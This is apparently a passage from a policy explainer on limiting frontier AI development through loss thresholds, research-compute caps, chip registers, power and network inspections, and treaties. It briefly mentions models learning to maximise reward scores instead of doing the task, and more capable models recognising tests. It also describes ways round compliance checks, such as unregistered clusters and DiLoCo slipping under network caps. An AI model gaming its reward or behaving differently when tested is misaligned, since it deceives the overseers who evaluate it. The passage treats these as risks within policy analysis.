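A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although they are almost three years apart. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so the measure is more informative for 2026 than for earlier years.

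Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss could make models less safe, because companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's recent safety reports, models with more pretraining had lower (better) scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the more capable models were also better at recognising tests. He wants companies to use capability tests and outside auditors, track how much AI speeds up research, and wait before using a new model internally to develop the next one.

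Kaplan nevertheless calls loss "an excellent research tool", and Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". The figures in the table rule out using loss as the only limit, but not using it alongside a capability test. Loss would give an earlier warning, since a company can measure it during pretraining.

### Limiting research compute

Tadepalli concludes from his analysis of Anthropic's acceleration that regulation should restrict research compute. He attributes 36% of the acceleration to experiment compute growing faster than its earlier trend. On his account, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to about 1.6 times the old pace without that extra compute.

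Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, halving experiment compute while labour stays the same would reduce software progress by 27%. But if AI quadrupled labour, a limit would have to cut a company's experiment compute by 82% to keep software progress at today's pace. Much smaller cuts would be enough if labour and compute are poor substitutes. One version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate suggests that they are and the other suggests that they are not, so nobody can yet say what limit would produce a given slowdown.

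*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of task that a model can complete, and predicts that halving the growth rate of compute over several years would also halve the growth rate of that length. Tests on two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, fit the relationship the theory assumes between training compute and task length. However, the theory also assumes that compute drives algorithmic progress, which leaves out the scenario that worries people most, in which AI systems doing research speed up that progress without more chips.

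### Checking whether everyone complies

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It also conceded that hiding a training run is much easier than hiding a missile silo, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. A practical system would need several checks that make up for each other's gaps.

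The first is a register of chips. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number and buyer, owners would report where it was, and inspectors would compare the two lists. Even small gaps would matter, because companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If 1% of them, or about 200,000, were missing from the register and someone gathered them in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. Estimates of the number of chips already smuggled into China range from about half of that 200,000 to many times more.

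Inspectors visiting a data centre could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. Inspections would have to be at short notice so that owners could not borrow chips from another site for the day.

Electricity readings can set an upper limit on how much computation a site has performed. Ten megawatts can power NVIDIA GB200s equivalent to about 12,000 H100s, which would need four months to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. An inspector who knows the power supply can therefore rule out that the site completed a run of that size in one month, even without seeing the chips. The limit becomes less useful as newer chips do more work per watt.

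Power readings cannot distinguish training from other work, but network measurements could help. In ordinary data parallelism, each copy of a model with 70 billion weights sends about 280 GB at every training step. If an agreement capped the links between groups of chips at 10 gigabits per second, each exchange would take almost four minutes, which would make this kind of training impractical. But if a developer used DiLoCo to exchange updates only once every 100 steps, the exchanges would add just over two seconds per step on average. Preventing this would require a much lower cap, which would interfere with legitimate work such as weather simulation.

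None of these checks shows how a company divides its compute between research, training and customers. Embedded evaluators could learn this from internal records if they had the access that Amodei described. Mowshowitz argues that companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

Without such access, outsiders depend on what companies tell them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the new run start. The company also decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved the date, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law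 may be a better check on such claims than any existing AI law.

### How Anthropic counted its safety work

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed part of how it divides its computing power. The Indian Express reported that, in a sample week, safety work received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI itself. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

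Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it classified work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. It also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of the staff or ideas could be larger than its 6% share of compute. But one week may not be typical, and Anthropic classified the work itself.

The absolute amount of computing power for safety research is large by public standards. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them went to research, as at OpenAI, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents, more than 25 times the newest chips in the NAIRR pilot. A percentage is a poor basis for an agreement to slow down, because a company that quadrupled its research compute and kept the safety share at 6% would also have quadrupled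 its capability research. Such an agreement would need totals, which companies treat as commercial secrets.

### Objections and replies

Competition law is an obstacle to any deal among companies. In most countries, competitors who agree to produce less, or to delay a better product, risk prosecution whatever their motive. Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Companies run less legal risk if each adopts a published standard independently, but then any of them can drop it. A limit set by law avoids the risk of prosecution for collusion because companies are obeying a statute, not an agreement with competitors.

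Companies also fear rivals who do not sign. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers within weeks. It also notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This is an argument for binding rules within a country, but such rules would not cover rivals in other countries.

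ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Chinese models are about seven months behind, and ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. If American developers slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy. American compute also matters less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, and by that measure halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

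That calculation covers a single cut. A fixed cap is riskier because the other side's compute keeps growing. If American companies froze their compute and Chinese companies quadrupled theirs every year, a 16-fold advantage would disappear in two years. ChinaTalk's case is therefore stronger for a temporary slowdown than for an indefinite one.

Efficiency gains are a further difficulty because they make unmonitored clusters more capable every year. About 16,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, 2,700 could train an equally good model a year later, and 450 the year after that. This worry grew after the disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP. Plan A is a proposal that relies on monitoring large clusters while making developers publish their algorithmic advances. A commenter in backslashN's discussion concluded that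 secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which may still be above 10^26 FLOP.

The draft treaty deals with this by restricting research as well as hardware. That is logically consistent but makes the treaty much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to judge what scientists were working on, and a new algorithm can be short enough to send by email.

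The last objection is that limits would delay useful discoveries. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* mentions new cures and robots as benefits that a slowdown could postpone. 80,000 Hours replies that people could keep using existing models and are far from making full use of them. This reply is persuasive for businesses that have barely adopted current AI, but less so for patients with diseases that only a better model might help cure.

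Cluster limits would also restrict large scientific simulations. Limits on AI companies' research compute would not affect other scientists, but they could reduce safety research unless the rules exempted it. An exemption would give every company a reason to label its work as safety research, and Anthropic's figures depend heavily on how it classifies work that serves both safety and capabilities.

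### Where governments stand

No law in force in the European Union or the United States caps the compute a company may use for training or research. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an American regulator with the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. The regulator would oversee developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic wants to replace the compute threshold with capability tests over time.

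President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and both he and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections and may push for AI safety rules. Some lawmakers want a dedicated Senate committee for AI policy. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

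A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need the United States and China to lead it together. The United States currently restricts the chips that China can buy, and Amodei supports tighter restrictions while hoping for an eventual agreement. Export controls could push China to negotiate, but they also give it reason to suspect that any limit is meant to keep it behind. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.
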